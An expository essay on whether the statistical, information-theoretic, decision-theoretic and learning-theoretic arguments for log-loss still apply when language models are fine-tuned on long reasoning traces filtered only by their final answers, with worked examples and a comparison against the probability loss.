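# Whether the classical arguments for log-loss hold when fine-tuning language models on long reasoning traces with checked answers

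## The fine-tuning setup and the question about its loss

In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text and train it further to reproduce responses they have collected. When they want a model that solves problems in mathematics, science or programming, those responses are mostly worked solutions, with the reasoning written out before the answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. Nearly everyone uses log-loss, also known as negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text it should reproduce. Statistics, information theory, decision theory and learning theory each have an argument for log-loss, and all four arguments are older than large language models. The question is whether they still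 hold when the text is a long chain of reasoning and the model has already learned most of what it contains.

### Tokens, traces and the formula

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand or more. A token may be a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

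Pretraining is the long first stage, in which developers adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) so that it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of documents. The result is called a pretrained model, or base model. It already gives high probability to much of the text used in fine-tuning, including most tokens of a maths solution that was never in its training text. Its token probabilities before fine-tuning are called the base-model prior.

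Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, split each training response into two parts, y = [r; a], where r is the written-out reasoning and a is the final answer. The reasoning part is the trace, or chain of thought. Fine-tuning treats both parts alike. If x is the problem and y₁, …, y_N are the tokens of the trace and the answer in order, the log-loss of the example is

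$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{N} -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Training changes θ to lower the average of this sum over the dataset. The two sides are equal because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum.

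Each term depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that appears in the training text. With natural logarithms, a token of probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, a token of probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and the term grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The model predicts each token from the earlier tokens in the training text, including any wrong ones, and never from tokens it generated itself.

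### How answer-checked data is made

Developers usually get reasoning traces from another model, often a stronger one called the teacher. Because models make mistakes, developers filter the traces, usually by using problems with known answers. A program samples several traces for each problem and keeps those whose final answer matches the reference answer. This is called rejection sampling, and the traces kept are called answer-checked data. The pass rate is the probability that a sampled trace ends in the correct answer.

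Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, gave an early version of the recipe. They prompted a six-billion-parameter model to write out reasoning for arithmetic, commonsense and grade-school maths questions, trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated the process. They listed as an advantage that nobody had to check the reasoning itself, and they stated their assumption that reasoning that reaches a correct answer is better than reasoning that does not. When the model answered incorrectly, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked it for a justification, and trained it on that justification as if there had been no hint.

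By 2025 the same recipe was in use at a much larger scale. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled multiple responses per prompt from a partly trained version of its model and kept only the correct ones, which yielded about 600,000 reasoning examples. The maths examples averaged 6,094 tokens. Fixed rules decided correctness where the answer had a predictable form, such as a number in a box. For other responses, a second model compared them with references. The sample instructions for that model mention the reasoning as well as the conclusion, so this part of the data is a partial exception to checking only the answer. DeepSeek's other filters on the reasoning concerned its presentation, and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

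Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Math*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the teacher. They first dropped every problem it solved in more than 80% of quick attempts, then drew eight solutions per remaining problem in each of six settings. A judge model compared each solution's final answer with the expected one, and they discarded solutions that didn't match. This left 7.5 million solutions, some as long as 128,000 tokens. For some problems, the expected answer was itself the majority answer among the teacher's own solutions.

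The rule is to keep [r; a] whenever a matches the reference answer a*, regardless of what the trace r contains. A 6,000-token solution can pass with any number of errors in its trace, provided the final answer is right. *EntroCoT* (2026) gives an example in which a trace applies the geometric mean formula to a question about the arithmetic mean and still gets the correct answer, because the input numbers are all the same.

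The rule also rejects correct steps. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) used two language models to grade the reasoning in 10,000 wrong solutions from each of its datasets, and concluded that most of the intermediate reasoning was correct and useful. The grades came from models rather than mathematicians, but the finding is unsurprising, since one mistake in the last line can give an otherwise good solution the wrong answer.

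Comparing answers is fairly dependable for maths and much less so elsewhere. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review, reports that rule-based answer checkers for mathematics have a precision of at least 0.99, so at most one accepted answer in a hundred is wrong. Their average recall is 0.86 to 0.93, so they reject roughly a tenth of the correct answers, and on general-science questions recall drops to between 0.35 and 0.58. The checkers' errors therefore mostly remove good data, and the wrong material that remains is nearly all in the reasoning.

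Some widely used training data does not get even this check. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tried many ways of filtering answers and found that none improved the trained model significantly. To train an open model, *Olmo 3* (2025) then used about 753,000 maths examples built from the OpenThoughts data, which it screened for problems such as incompleteness and repetition, alongside about 105,000 from a verified collection. Answer-checked data is thus better supervised, because without the check the final answer may be wrong as well.

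### A worked example

A small invented problem shows what log-loss does with such data. *Maya fills 3 bags with 4 apples each and then gives away 5 apples. How many apples does she have left?* The reference answer is 7. A teacher model produces this solution:

*Altogether 3 × 4 = 13. 12 − 5 = 7. Answer: 7*

The opening word is arbitrary, since "First" or "So" would have worked as well. The product is wrong, because 3 × 4 is 12, but the next line continues from 12 without comment, so the final answer is still correct. A program that compares the final answer, 7, with the reference answer, also 7, keeps the example.

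The table counts every word, number and sign as one token and gives each an invented probability under the base model, before any fine-tuning.

| Token | Probability | Log-loss | Remark |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Altogether | 0.02 | 3.91 | arbitrary wording |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.11 | |
| × | 0.90 | 0.11 | |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | |
| = | 0.98 | 0.02 | |
| 13 | 0.01 | 4.61 | wrong product |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 | |
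| 12 | 0.40 | 0.92 | silent correction |
| − | 0.95 | 0.05 | |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | |
| = | 0.98 | 0.02 | |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.03 | |
| . | 0.90 | 0.11 | |
| Answer | 0.80 | 0.22 | |
| : | 0.98 | 0.02 | |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.01 | the only token the check covers |
| **Sum** | | **10.4** | |

"Altogether" and "13" contribute 8.5 of the 10.4, or 82 percent. Adding the "12" that corrects the slip brings the share to about 91 percent, from three of the sixteen tokens. The final 7, the only token that anyone checked, contributes 0.1 percent.

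So the cheapest way to lower the loss on this example is to make the unlikely tokens less unlikely. Raising the probability of "13" from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the sum by 0.69, exactly as much as raising some other token from 0.5 to certainty. Raising the final 7 to certainty gains 0.01. Nothing in the formula separates a harmless quirk of wording from a false product or a useful correction, since all three enter only through their probabilities. (Minus the probability itself, with no logarithm, is also a possible loss, and it would weigh these sixteen tokens quite differently.)

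The numbers are made up but plausible. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities that four base models gave to the tokens of a maths training set before fine-tuning. The models' average probabilities ranged from 0.76 to 0.81, and between 73 and 81 percent of the tokens had a probability above 0.55. In the apple example, the average is 0.78, and 13 of the 16 tokens are above 0.55.

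### The question

In an appendix to the same paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Li and colleagues list the classical arguments for log-loss: it gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, minimises a divergence between distributions, rewards honest probabilities, and is an easily optimised substitute for the error rate. They object that these arguments "assume training from scratch on simple classification tasks", and that fine-tuning on reasoning is a different situation.

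Simple classification means something like this. A model starts from random parameters and learns to sort photographs into ten kinds. Each photograph has one label, the label is nearly always right, and the people who use the model care about that same label. Fine-tuning on traces departs from this in four ways:

- **Start.** Training begins from a pretrained model, whose base-model prior already favours most of the text.
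- **Length.** The model has to reproduce a long sequence and not a single label. The number of tokens in a trace is its horizon, and it often runs into the thousands. On one set of maths problems, *Learning to Reason* (2025) reports average responses of about 15,500 tokens from DeepSeek-R1 and 3,500 from gpt-oss-120b.
- **Noise.** Some training tokens differ from the correct ones, as "13" does in the apple example. This is label noise. "Altogether" is not, because it is one of several good choices.
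- **Scoring.** Developers judge the finished model by its final answers, although the loss adds up every token on the way there.

Li and colleagues write only that the premises for log-loss "might no longer hold". They focus on experiments and on a theorem about the first moments of training. In the experiments, a different loss helped a great deal on some tasks and failed completely on others. Li and colleagues do not examine which premise each of the four classical arguments needs. Their conference slide draws the contrast slightly differently, listing the large vocabulary and omitting answer-only scoring.

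The objection therefore has to be tested against each argument separately, because a theorem may hold regardless of where training starts and still depend heavily on clean labels, or the reverse. A failed premise removes a reason for using log-loss, but showing that another loss does better, and on which data, requires a separate argument or experiment.

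## Four classical arguments for log-loss and what each assumes

All four arguments describe a model whose log-loss is already as low as it can go. They differ in which property of that model they establish, and a blank with three possible tokens is enough to show what they have in common. Suppose token A fills the blank with probability 0.7, B with 0.2 and C with 0.1. Write q for these true probabilities and p for the ones a model assigns. Over many such blanks, the average log-loss settles at its expected value,

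$$L(p) = -0.7\log p_A - 0.2\log p_B - 0.1\log p_C .$$

| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Expected log-loss |
|---|---:|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.099 |
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.825 |
| **0.70, 0.20, 0.10** | **0.802** |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.835 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.396 |

The true probabilities give the lowest value in the table, and no other choice of p does better. A language model computes a score zᵢ for each token, known as its logit, and converts the scores into probabilities by pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating the expected loss with respect to a logit gives

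$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - q_i .$$

Each small step of gradient descent on the logits therefore lowers the score of any token whose probability is too high and raises the score of any token whose probability is too low. The descent stops only where p equals q, and this point is the minimum because L is convex in the logits (its graph is a single bowl with no separate dips). The loss there is 0.802, which is the entropy of q, the uncertainty that no model can remove.

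### Maximum likelihood

The likelihood of a parameter setting is the probability that a model with those parameters assigns to the observed data. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the setting with the highest likelihood, which is also the one with the lowest total log-loss. For this argument, Li and colleagues cite a standard textbook and a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox on sequences of zeros and ones.

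UNC's *MLE Asymptotic Normality* (2024), a set of statistics slides, has a general version of the theorem. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent draws from a distribution f(x | θ₀) that belongs to the model family. Under some smoothness conditions there is a sequence of estimates θ̂ₙ, each a point where the gradient of the log-likelihood is zero, such that

$$\hat\theta_n \to \theta_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta_n-\theta_0) \Rightarrow \mathcal N\big(0,\, I(\theta_0)^{-1}\big).$$

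The left-hand statement is consistency, meaning that with enough data the estimate reaches the true parameters. The right-hand statement gives the size of the remaining error, which shrinks like 1/√n. I(θ₀) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the expected log-loss curves upward around the true parameters. Its inverse gives the Cramér-Rao bound, which MIT's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2013) describes as a lower bound on the variance of every unbiased estimator. Maximum likelihood reaches that bound in very large samples, which is why later lecture notes from MIT (2018) call it asymptotically efficient.

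The proof of consistency starts from the three-token table. By the law of large numbers, the average log-loss on the data approaches the expected log-loss, which is lowest at the truth. A Taylor expansion around θ₀ then yields the second statement. In the example, the maximum-likelihood estimate of each token's probability is the share of blanks it filled. For A, the standard error of that share after n blanks is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), or about 0.046 for 100 blanks and 0.0046 for 10,000.

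Other losses are consistent too. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that estimates fitted with any strictly proper scoring rule approach the true parameters as the sample grows. A loss is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only at the true probabilities. The advantage of log-loss is that it is also efficient, meaning that it makes the best use of a large sample, provided that the model family contains the true distribution.

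The theorem's conditions are stricter than its reputation suggests:

- **Independent draws from the distribution to be learned.** Datasets with several traces for the same problem already break the independence. This is repairable: Shalizi, reviewing a monograph by the econometrician Halbert White, describes extensions to dependent and heterogeneous data.
- **A well-specified model.** Some parameter setting must reproduce the data's distribution exactly.
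- **Identifiable parameters.** Different settings must give different distributions, and the Fisher information must be invertible. Neural networks fail here. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters and leaves every prediction as it was. Convergence of the predicted probabilities can survive this, but the formula for the error in the parameters can't be used as it stands.
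- **Data that grows while the model stays the same size.** For their maths experiments Li and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 67,000 examples, which is nowhere near that limit.
- **The right stationary point.** The theorem guarantees that some point of zero gradient lies close to the truth. If there are several such points, it doesn't follow that an optimiser will stop at that one.

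Log-loss can still be useful when the second condition fails. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) treats the case in which no parameter setting matches the data. Maximum likelihood then converges to the member of the family closest to the true distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence (defined below), but the efficiency result no longer holds. With a correct model, two ways of measuring the curvature of the log-likelihood agree, which simplifies the variance to I(θ₀)⁻¹. With a wrong model they generally disagree, and statisticians compute standard errors with a longer formula, the sandwich estimator.

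### Divergence and code length

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a distribution p lies from a distribution q:

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The proof takes one line: minus the logarithm is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality D(q‖p) is at least −log Σᵢ qᵢ(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is −log 1 = 0. Splitting the logarithm in the definition then gives

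$$\underbrace{-\sum_i q_i\log p_i}_{\text{expected log-loss}} \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_i q_i\log q_i}_{\text{entropy of } q} \;+\; D(q\,\|\,p).$$

The entropy does not depend on the model, so lowering the expected log-loss lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. In the table, the uniform guess has an expected log-loss of 1.099, of which 0.802 is entropy and 0.297 is KL divergence.

The same identity also describes data compression. An ideal code designed for the probabilities p uses −log₂ pᵢ bits for outcome i, so common outcomes get short codewords. A code designed for the true probabilities takes 1.16 bits on average to encode the blank. A code that treats A, B and C as equally likely takes 1.58 bits, and the extra 0.43 bits are the KL divergence expressed in bits. Minimising log-loss on a dataset therefore means looking for the model that would compress it best.

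This argument assumes little. The identity holds for any q, for any p that gives some probability to everything q can produce, and for a single token as well as a whole trace. The model doesn't have to be well specified, since even a poor family has a member closest to q. Developers need data only because they don't know q and so have to replace the expectation with an average over samples.

It does need a reason to care about this particular divergence, as the apple problem shows. Encoding the whole solution takes roughly 15 bits, and about 12 of them go to "Altogether" and the false "13". A compression program has to store both tokens to restore the text exactly, but someone learning arithmetic needs neither.

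KL divergence also depends on direction. For the overconfident model in the last row of the table, D(q‖p) is 0.59 and D(p‖q) is 0.28. Log-loss uses the direction that penalises a model for giving too little probability to what occurs in the data, and the penalty is infinite if that probability is zero. A model with low log-loss must therefore keep some probability on everything in the training distribution, including mistakes.

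When the model can match q exactly, every divergence is zero at q, so the choice of divergence does not change the optimum. The choice can matter when the model is misspecified, meaning it cannot match q. Suppose a model can only produce probabilities that fall by a constant ratio from A to B to C, and the true values are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which do not fit that pattern. Minimising log-loss gives about 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08, whereas minimising the squared distance to q gives about 0.70, 0.23 and 0.07. Each answer is the closest available by its own measure, and information theory does not determine which measure a developer of maths models should prefer.

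### Honest probabilities

The decision-theoretic argument comes from the study of human forecasters, and weather forecasters above all. If someone pays a forecaster according to how the forecast turned out, which payment rule makes it worthwhile to report what she really believes? Writers on the subject use two sign conventions, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats the score as a loss to minimise. In that form, a loss ℓ(p, i) for forecasting p when outcome i occurs is strictly proper if

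$$\sum_i q_i\,\ell(p,i)\;\ge\;\sum_i q_i\,\ell(q,i)\quad\text{for all } p \text{ and } q,$$

with equality only when p = q. A forecaster who believes q then expects to do worse by reporting anything else.

Log-loss passes the test, by the identity above. So do infinitely many other losses. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of a theorem that they credit to McCarthy and Savage: apart from some conditions on infinite values, the strictly proper losses are exactly those of the form

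$$\ell(p,i) = -\,G(p)\;-\;G'_i(p)\;+\;\sum_j p_j\,G'_j(p),$$

where G is a strictly convex function of the forecast and G′ is its gradient (or a substitute for the gradient at a corner). The idea behind it is geometric. Averaged over q, the right-hand side is minus the height at q of the plane that touches G at p. A plane tangent to a bowl lies below the bowl everywhere except at the point of contact, so the expected loss is smallest when the forecaster picks p = q.

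Taking G(p) = Σ pⱼ log pⱼ gives log-loss, and taking G(p) = Σ pⱼ² − 1 gives the Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between the forecast and the outcome. The forecasting site Metaculus scores its users with a logarithmic score, and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

The argument singles out log-loss only if it also assumes locality, which means that the loss depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the blank turns out to be A. Forecasts of (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) both have a log-loss of 0.22, but their Brier scores are 0.08 and 0.06 because the Brier score also depends on how the remaining 0.2 is spread over the wrong answers.

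Gneiting and Raftery report a 1979 result by the statistician José Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, every proper local rule is a multiple of the logarithm plus a term that the forecaster cannot influence. In the notation used here,

$$\ell(p,i) = -a\log p_i + c_i,\qquad a\ge 0,$$

and strict propriety rules out a = 0. The uniqueness requires at least three possible outcomes, a condition that the encyclopedia article *Scoring rule* includes and that shorter statements tend to drop.

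For smooth losses, a short calculation shows where three outcomes come in. Let ℓᵢ(pᵢ) be the local loss when outcome i occurs. If the expected loss is lowest at p = q, then small transfers of probability from one outcome to another must leave it unchanged to first order. This forces qᵢ ℓᵢ′(qᵢ) to be the same number for every i. Now hold q₁ fixed and move probability between outcomes 2 and 3. The expression for outcome 1 has not changed, so the expressions for 2 and 3 cannot change either, although q₂ and q₃ have. It follows that q ℓ′(q) is a constant, say −a, and integrating ℓ′(q) = −a/q gives −a log q plus a constant. With only two outcomes the step fails, because fixing one probability fixes the other. Every loss for yes-or-no questions is then local in a trivial sense, and the Brier score qualifies alongside log-loss. Vocabularies of a hundred thousand tokens meet the condition with room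 to spare. (For real-valued quantities such as temperature, Ehm and Gneiting (2011) work with a looser definition of locality that admits other rules, but tokens are discrete.)

The value of locality is disputed. Bernardo defended it for judging a scientist's final conclusions, arguing that only the probability placed on the true value should count. Gneiting and Raftery answer that this "seems subject to debate" and mention atmospheric scientists who want credit for near misses. In the apple example, the log-loss on "Altogether" is the same whether the rest of the probability goes to other sensible openings or to gibberish. Locality also saves little computation at the token level, because a language model already computes the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which is all a Brier score needs. The computational case for locality is stronger for entire traces, since a Brier score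 would require an infeasible sum of squared probabilities over all possible traces.

The argument also applies less fully to training than its language of honest forecasting suggests. It assumes a forecaster who already has beliefs and can report any distribution, whereas a model in training has a limited family of distributions and a finite sample. The model's probabilities match the true ones only if the family includes them and the optimiser finds them. Li and colleagues summarise the classical view as log-loss "ensuring calibrated probabilities", which strict propriety does only at the minimum of the expected loss. It does not bound miscalibration elsewhere. Some losses, such as the probability loss, are not strictly proper, and the next section works out the consequences.

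### A substitute for the error rate

The argument from learning theory starts with a different goal: making few mistakes. For the three-token blank, the best policy is to guess A every time and be wrong 30 percent of the time. Statisticians call this lowest possible error rate the Bayes risk, and a method is Bayes consistent if its error rate approaches the Bayes risk as the data grows. This goal is much less demanding than getting the probabilities right. A model that reports 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and one that reports 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 both guess A, so both reach the Bayes risk.

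Minimising the number of mistakes directly is hard. A small change in the parameters usually flips no predictions, so the gradient of the count is zero nearly everywhere, and for many families of models finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable. Developers therefore minimise a smoother function, called a surrogate, and hope that the number of mistakes falls too.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when that hope is justified for labels with two values, y = +1 and y = −1. The model produces a score f(x) and predicts its sign. The surrogate loss is φ(y f(x)), a function of the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. Log-loss corresponds to φ(α) = log(1 + e^(−α)). Write R for the error rate, R_φ for the expected surrogate loss and a star for the lowest value that any function f can reach. Their theorem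 is

$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big)\;\le\;R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*,$$

where ψ is a function that they compute from φ. The bound is useful when φ is classification-calibrated. That means that, for any x where one label is likelier than the other, forcing the score to have the wrong sign always makes the lowest achievable surrogate loss strictly higher. Under that condition, driving the surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the error rate to the Bayes risk. For convex φ the condition reduces to a check at a single point: φ must be differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. Log-loss has slope −1/2.

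The proof starts at a single x. If one of the two labels has probability η, choosing the less likely one adds |2η − 1| to the error rate and at least a calculable amount to the surrogate loss. The function ψ is the largest convex function that never exceeds this minimum increase in surrogate loss, plotted against the increase in error rate. Averaging over x and applying Jensen's inequality completes the proof.

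For log-loss, ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2, which gives

$$R(f)-R^*\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,\big(R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*\big)}.$$

The square root makes this a weak guarantee for a model that has not quite reached the minimum. Suppose the right answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" 60 percent of the time, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 49.9 percent. Its expected log-loss is only 0.02 above the minimum, but it answers "no" and is wrong 60 percent of the time, when answering "yes" would make it wrong 40 percent of the time. Bartlett and colleagues prove that their bound cannot be improved in general, so anyone who uses the surrogate has to accept cases like this one.

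Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods*, established conditions for consistency with more than two classes. Log-loss is minimized when p equals q, so the token with the highest probability under the model is then the most likely token. The square-root bound also extends to more than two classes by Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total difference between two distributions to the square root of twice their KL divergence. Whole traces are harder because, if each possible trace is a class, the number of classes grows exponentially with length. Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017) track this effect in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, obtain separate guarantees for log-loss on sequences, mainly by assuming that the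 model class contains the expert who produced them.

The word "convex" covers two claims in this argument. Log-loss is convex in the logits for every model, but it is convex in the parameters, which makes training tractable in theory, only when the logits are linear in the parameters, as in logistic regression. Bartlett and colleagues were explicit about this, and wrote in 2006 that convex methods "have largely displaced earlier nonconvex methods, such as neural networks". Neural networks have since returned to wide use, and because their loss is not convex in the parameters, the argument does not guarantee an easy optimisation problem in either pretraining from random parameters or fine-tuning. The lack of convexity therefore cannot distinguish fine-tuning from pretraining.

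A more serious problem for log-loss is that many other losses are also classification-calibrated, including the hinge loss of support vector machines, the exponential loss of the AdaBoost algorithm, and a truncated quadratic loss. Bartlett and colleagues even include a non-convex sigmoid loss, φ(α) = 1 − tanh(kα). With k = 1/2 and the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, this loss equals 2(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the correct label. This is the probability loss up to a constant and a factor of two. For two classes, the learning-theoretic argument therefore also supports the main competitor of log-loss, and with a better bound, because the inverse of ψ(θ) = |θ| has no square root. The argument is a reason to use some calibrated surrogate, but developers need other reasons to choose the logarithm.

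The error rate in these theorems is how often the single most likely label is wrong. When applied to fine-tuning, it counts failing to predict the word "Altogether" the same as getting the final answer wrong, whereas developers count only wrong final answers.

### Where the starting point comes in

None of the four theorems includes a starting point for training. Each describes the minimiser of a loss, or a model close to the minimum, and the location of the minimum does not depend on where training starts. The objection that these arguments assume training from scratch is therefore incorrect if taken literally.

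For example, suppose two models fill the three-token blank, one starting from equal probabilities and the other from 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, as an overconfident pretrained model might. After one step of gradient descent on the logits, with step size 1, the first model gives A a probability of 0.46 and the second gives it 0.97. After enough steps, both give it 0.70. Log-loss is convex in the logits, so neither model can get stuck at a worse solution.

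But the classical theorems leave out the effect of the starting point, which in this example accounts for the entire difference between the two models after one step. Fine-tuning runs are short, and Li and colleagues trained for only a single pass over the data. Their theorem covers only the first moments of training, while the classical theorems describe where training ends up, so both can be true.

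When data is scarce, the starting point can affect the outcome in a second way. Ten draws from the blank will not include C about 35 percent of the time. When that happens, the model with the lowest log-loss on those draws gives C zero probability, which makes it a bad model of the blank. Training that starts from a sensible estimate and stops before reaching the minimum can therefore do better than training that reaches it. The starting point also helps determine which solution the optimiser finds when a network has enough parameters to fit its training data in many ways.

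A fairer objection is therefore that the classical arguments assume training runs to completion on plentiful data. Training from scratch doesn't fully meet that assumption either, though pretraining on an enormous corpus comes much closer than one pass over 67,000 solutions. The complaint about "simple classification" is partly right, because the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues covers only two labels. The other three arguments apply to any finite set of outcomes, and a complete trace is formally one outcome.

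### Whose distribution is the true one

Clean training data is a premise of a different kind, because its failure does not go away with more data or longer training. In every theorem above, q is the distribution that produced the training examples. Nothing in the mathematics connects it to correct reasoning. For answer-checked data, if T(y | x) is the probability that the teacher model writes the response y = [r; a] to problem x, the distribution is

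$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{T(y\mid x)\;\mathbf 1\{a=a^*\}}{\text{pass rate on } x},$$

where the numerator is zero unless the answer a matches the reference answer a*. A trace with a false step and a right answer keeps its full share of this distribution. By the theorems' own standard it is not noise at all.

If an error replaces the correct token in the blank with C in one case out of ten, the training distribution becomes 0.63, 0.18 and 0.19 for A, B and C. A model trained with log-loss converges to those numbers, which put C ahead of B, and a larger sample only brings it closer to them. Consistency, minimal divergence and strict propriety all still hold, but for the corrupted distribution. The guarantee about error rates tolerates more errors, because A remains the likeliest token until errors of this kind reach 37.5 percent of cases. This helps a model that always outputs its top choice, but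 a model that samples from its probabilities will produce C nearly twice as often as it should.

The table sets out what each argument requires and what it delivers.

| | Maximum likelihood | KL divergence and code length | Strictly proper local score | Surrogate for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the minimum delivers** | True parameters, with the least variance in large samples | Closest distribution, shortest code | True probabilities | Fewest wrong top choices |
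| **Data from the distribution one wants** | Required | Required | Required | Required, but the top choice survives moderate noise |
| **Well-specified model** | Required; otherwise the KL-closest model, without efficiency | Not required | Required for exact probabilities | Required to reach the Bayes risk |
| **Plentiful data** | Required | Required to estimate the expectation | Required to estimate the expectation | Required to estimate the expectation |
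| **Full minimisation** | Required | Required | Required | Near-minimum gives a square-root bound |
| **Convexity** | Not required | Not required | Not required of the loss in the logits | Helps optimisation; not required for consistency |
| **Random starting point** | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| **Singles out log-loss?** | Only through efficiency | Yes, if KL divergence is the goal | Yes, given locality and three or more outcomes | No |

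## What happens when the loss is the probability instead of its logarithm

The simplest alternative to log-loss uses the same data and model but drops the logarithm. Each token then contributes −p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gave it. This contribution is always between −1 and 0, whereas log-loss has no upper limit.

Li and colleagues put both losses into one family with an adjustable exponent a:

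$$f_a(p)=\frac{1-p^a}{a}.$$

The loss (1 − pᵃ)/a equals 1 − p when a = 1. This differs from −p by a constant, so it trains a model in exactly the same way. As a shrinks to zero, the loss approaches −log p, because pᵃ = exp(a log p), which is close to 1 + a log p for small a. Values of a between 0 and 1 give compromises between the two losses. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.61 with the logarithm, 1.8 at a = 0.5 and 0.99 at a = 1.

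Zhang and Sabuncu proposed this family of losses in 2018 for classifiers with noisy labels, under the name generalized cross-entropy. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026) notes that the formula goes back to a 1988 generalisation of the logarithm in statistical physics. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) interprets the loss at a = 1, which is 1 − p, as the error rate of a classifier that draws its answer at random from its own probabilities.

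### How strongly each token pulls

To see what the exponent does in training, take the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit z of the observed token. The chain rule splits it into two factors,

$$\frac{\partial f_a}{\partial z}=f_a'(p)\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial z},\qquad f_a'(p)=-p^{a-1},\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial z}=p(1-p),$$

and multiplying them gives

$$\frac{\partial f_a}{\partial z}=-\,p^{a}(1-p).$$

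Gradient descent raises the observed token's logit in proportion to pᵃ(1 − p) and lowers every other token i's logit in proportion to pᵃpᵢ, so the changes sum to zero. (Li and colleagues omit the gradient's minus sign, which doesn't affect the weight.) All losses in the family share the factor 1 − p, which shrinks as the model learns the token. They differ in the factor pᵃ, which equals 1 for log-loss. For the probability loss it equals p, so the loss scales each observed token's update by that token's own probability.

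| Probability of the observed token | Weight under log-loss, 1 − p | Weight under probability loss, p(1 − p) | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |

In the apple problem, "Altogether" and the false "13" supply 57 percent of the total weight under log-loss and 3 percent under the probability loss. The largest share under the probability loss, 23 percent, goes to "12", where the trace corrects the error without comment. The full stop after "13" and the word "Answer" get 15 percent each. The final 7 gets 1 percent, the same as "13", because p(1 − p) is the same at 0.99 and at 0.01. So the probability loss doesn't separate right tokens from wrong ones any better than log-loss does. It gives little weight to any token with a very low probability under the base model, whether that token is part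 of a brilliant correct step or a false product.

The total weight on the example also falls, from 3.46 to 1.04. This matters less than how the weight is divided among tokens, because the experiments by Li and colleagues and those on Dynamic Fine-Tuning (below) both used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients.

For the family of losses with exponent a, the weight peaks at p = a/(a + 1). The peak is at 0 for log-loss, 0.5 for the probability loss, and 0.91 for a = 10, the most extreme exponent that Li and colleagues tried. They also prove a more general result. For any smooth decreasing loss f, the weight is −f′(p) p(1 − p). If f is convex, −f′ shrinks as p grows, and p(1 − p) falls once p passes 0.5, so the weight peaks at or below 0.5. If f is concave, −f′ grows with p and the peak is at or above 0.5. Convex losses therefore give the most weight to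 unlikely tokens, and concave losses to likely ones. The probability loss is linear, so it is both convex and concave, and its peak is at exactly 0.5.

Li and colleagues call a loss *prior-leaning* if most of its gradient weight falls on tokens with medium or high probability under the model, and *prior-averse* if most of it falls on tokens with low probability. They leave the dividing threshold open. With a threshold of 0.5, three tokens of the apple solution count as unlikely. They carry 74 percent of the weight under log-loss and 26 percent under the probability loss, so on this text log-loss is prior-averse and the probability loss is prior-leaning. Focal loss, which computer-vision researchers designed to concentrate on hard examples, is more prior-averse than log-loss. The loss log(1 − p) is more prior-leaning than the probability loss, because it weights each token by p and so gives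 the most weight to tokens that are already almost certain.

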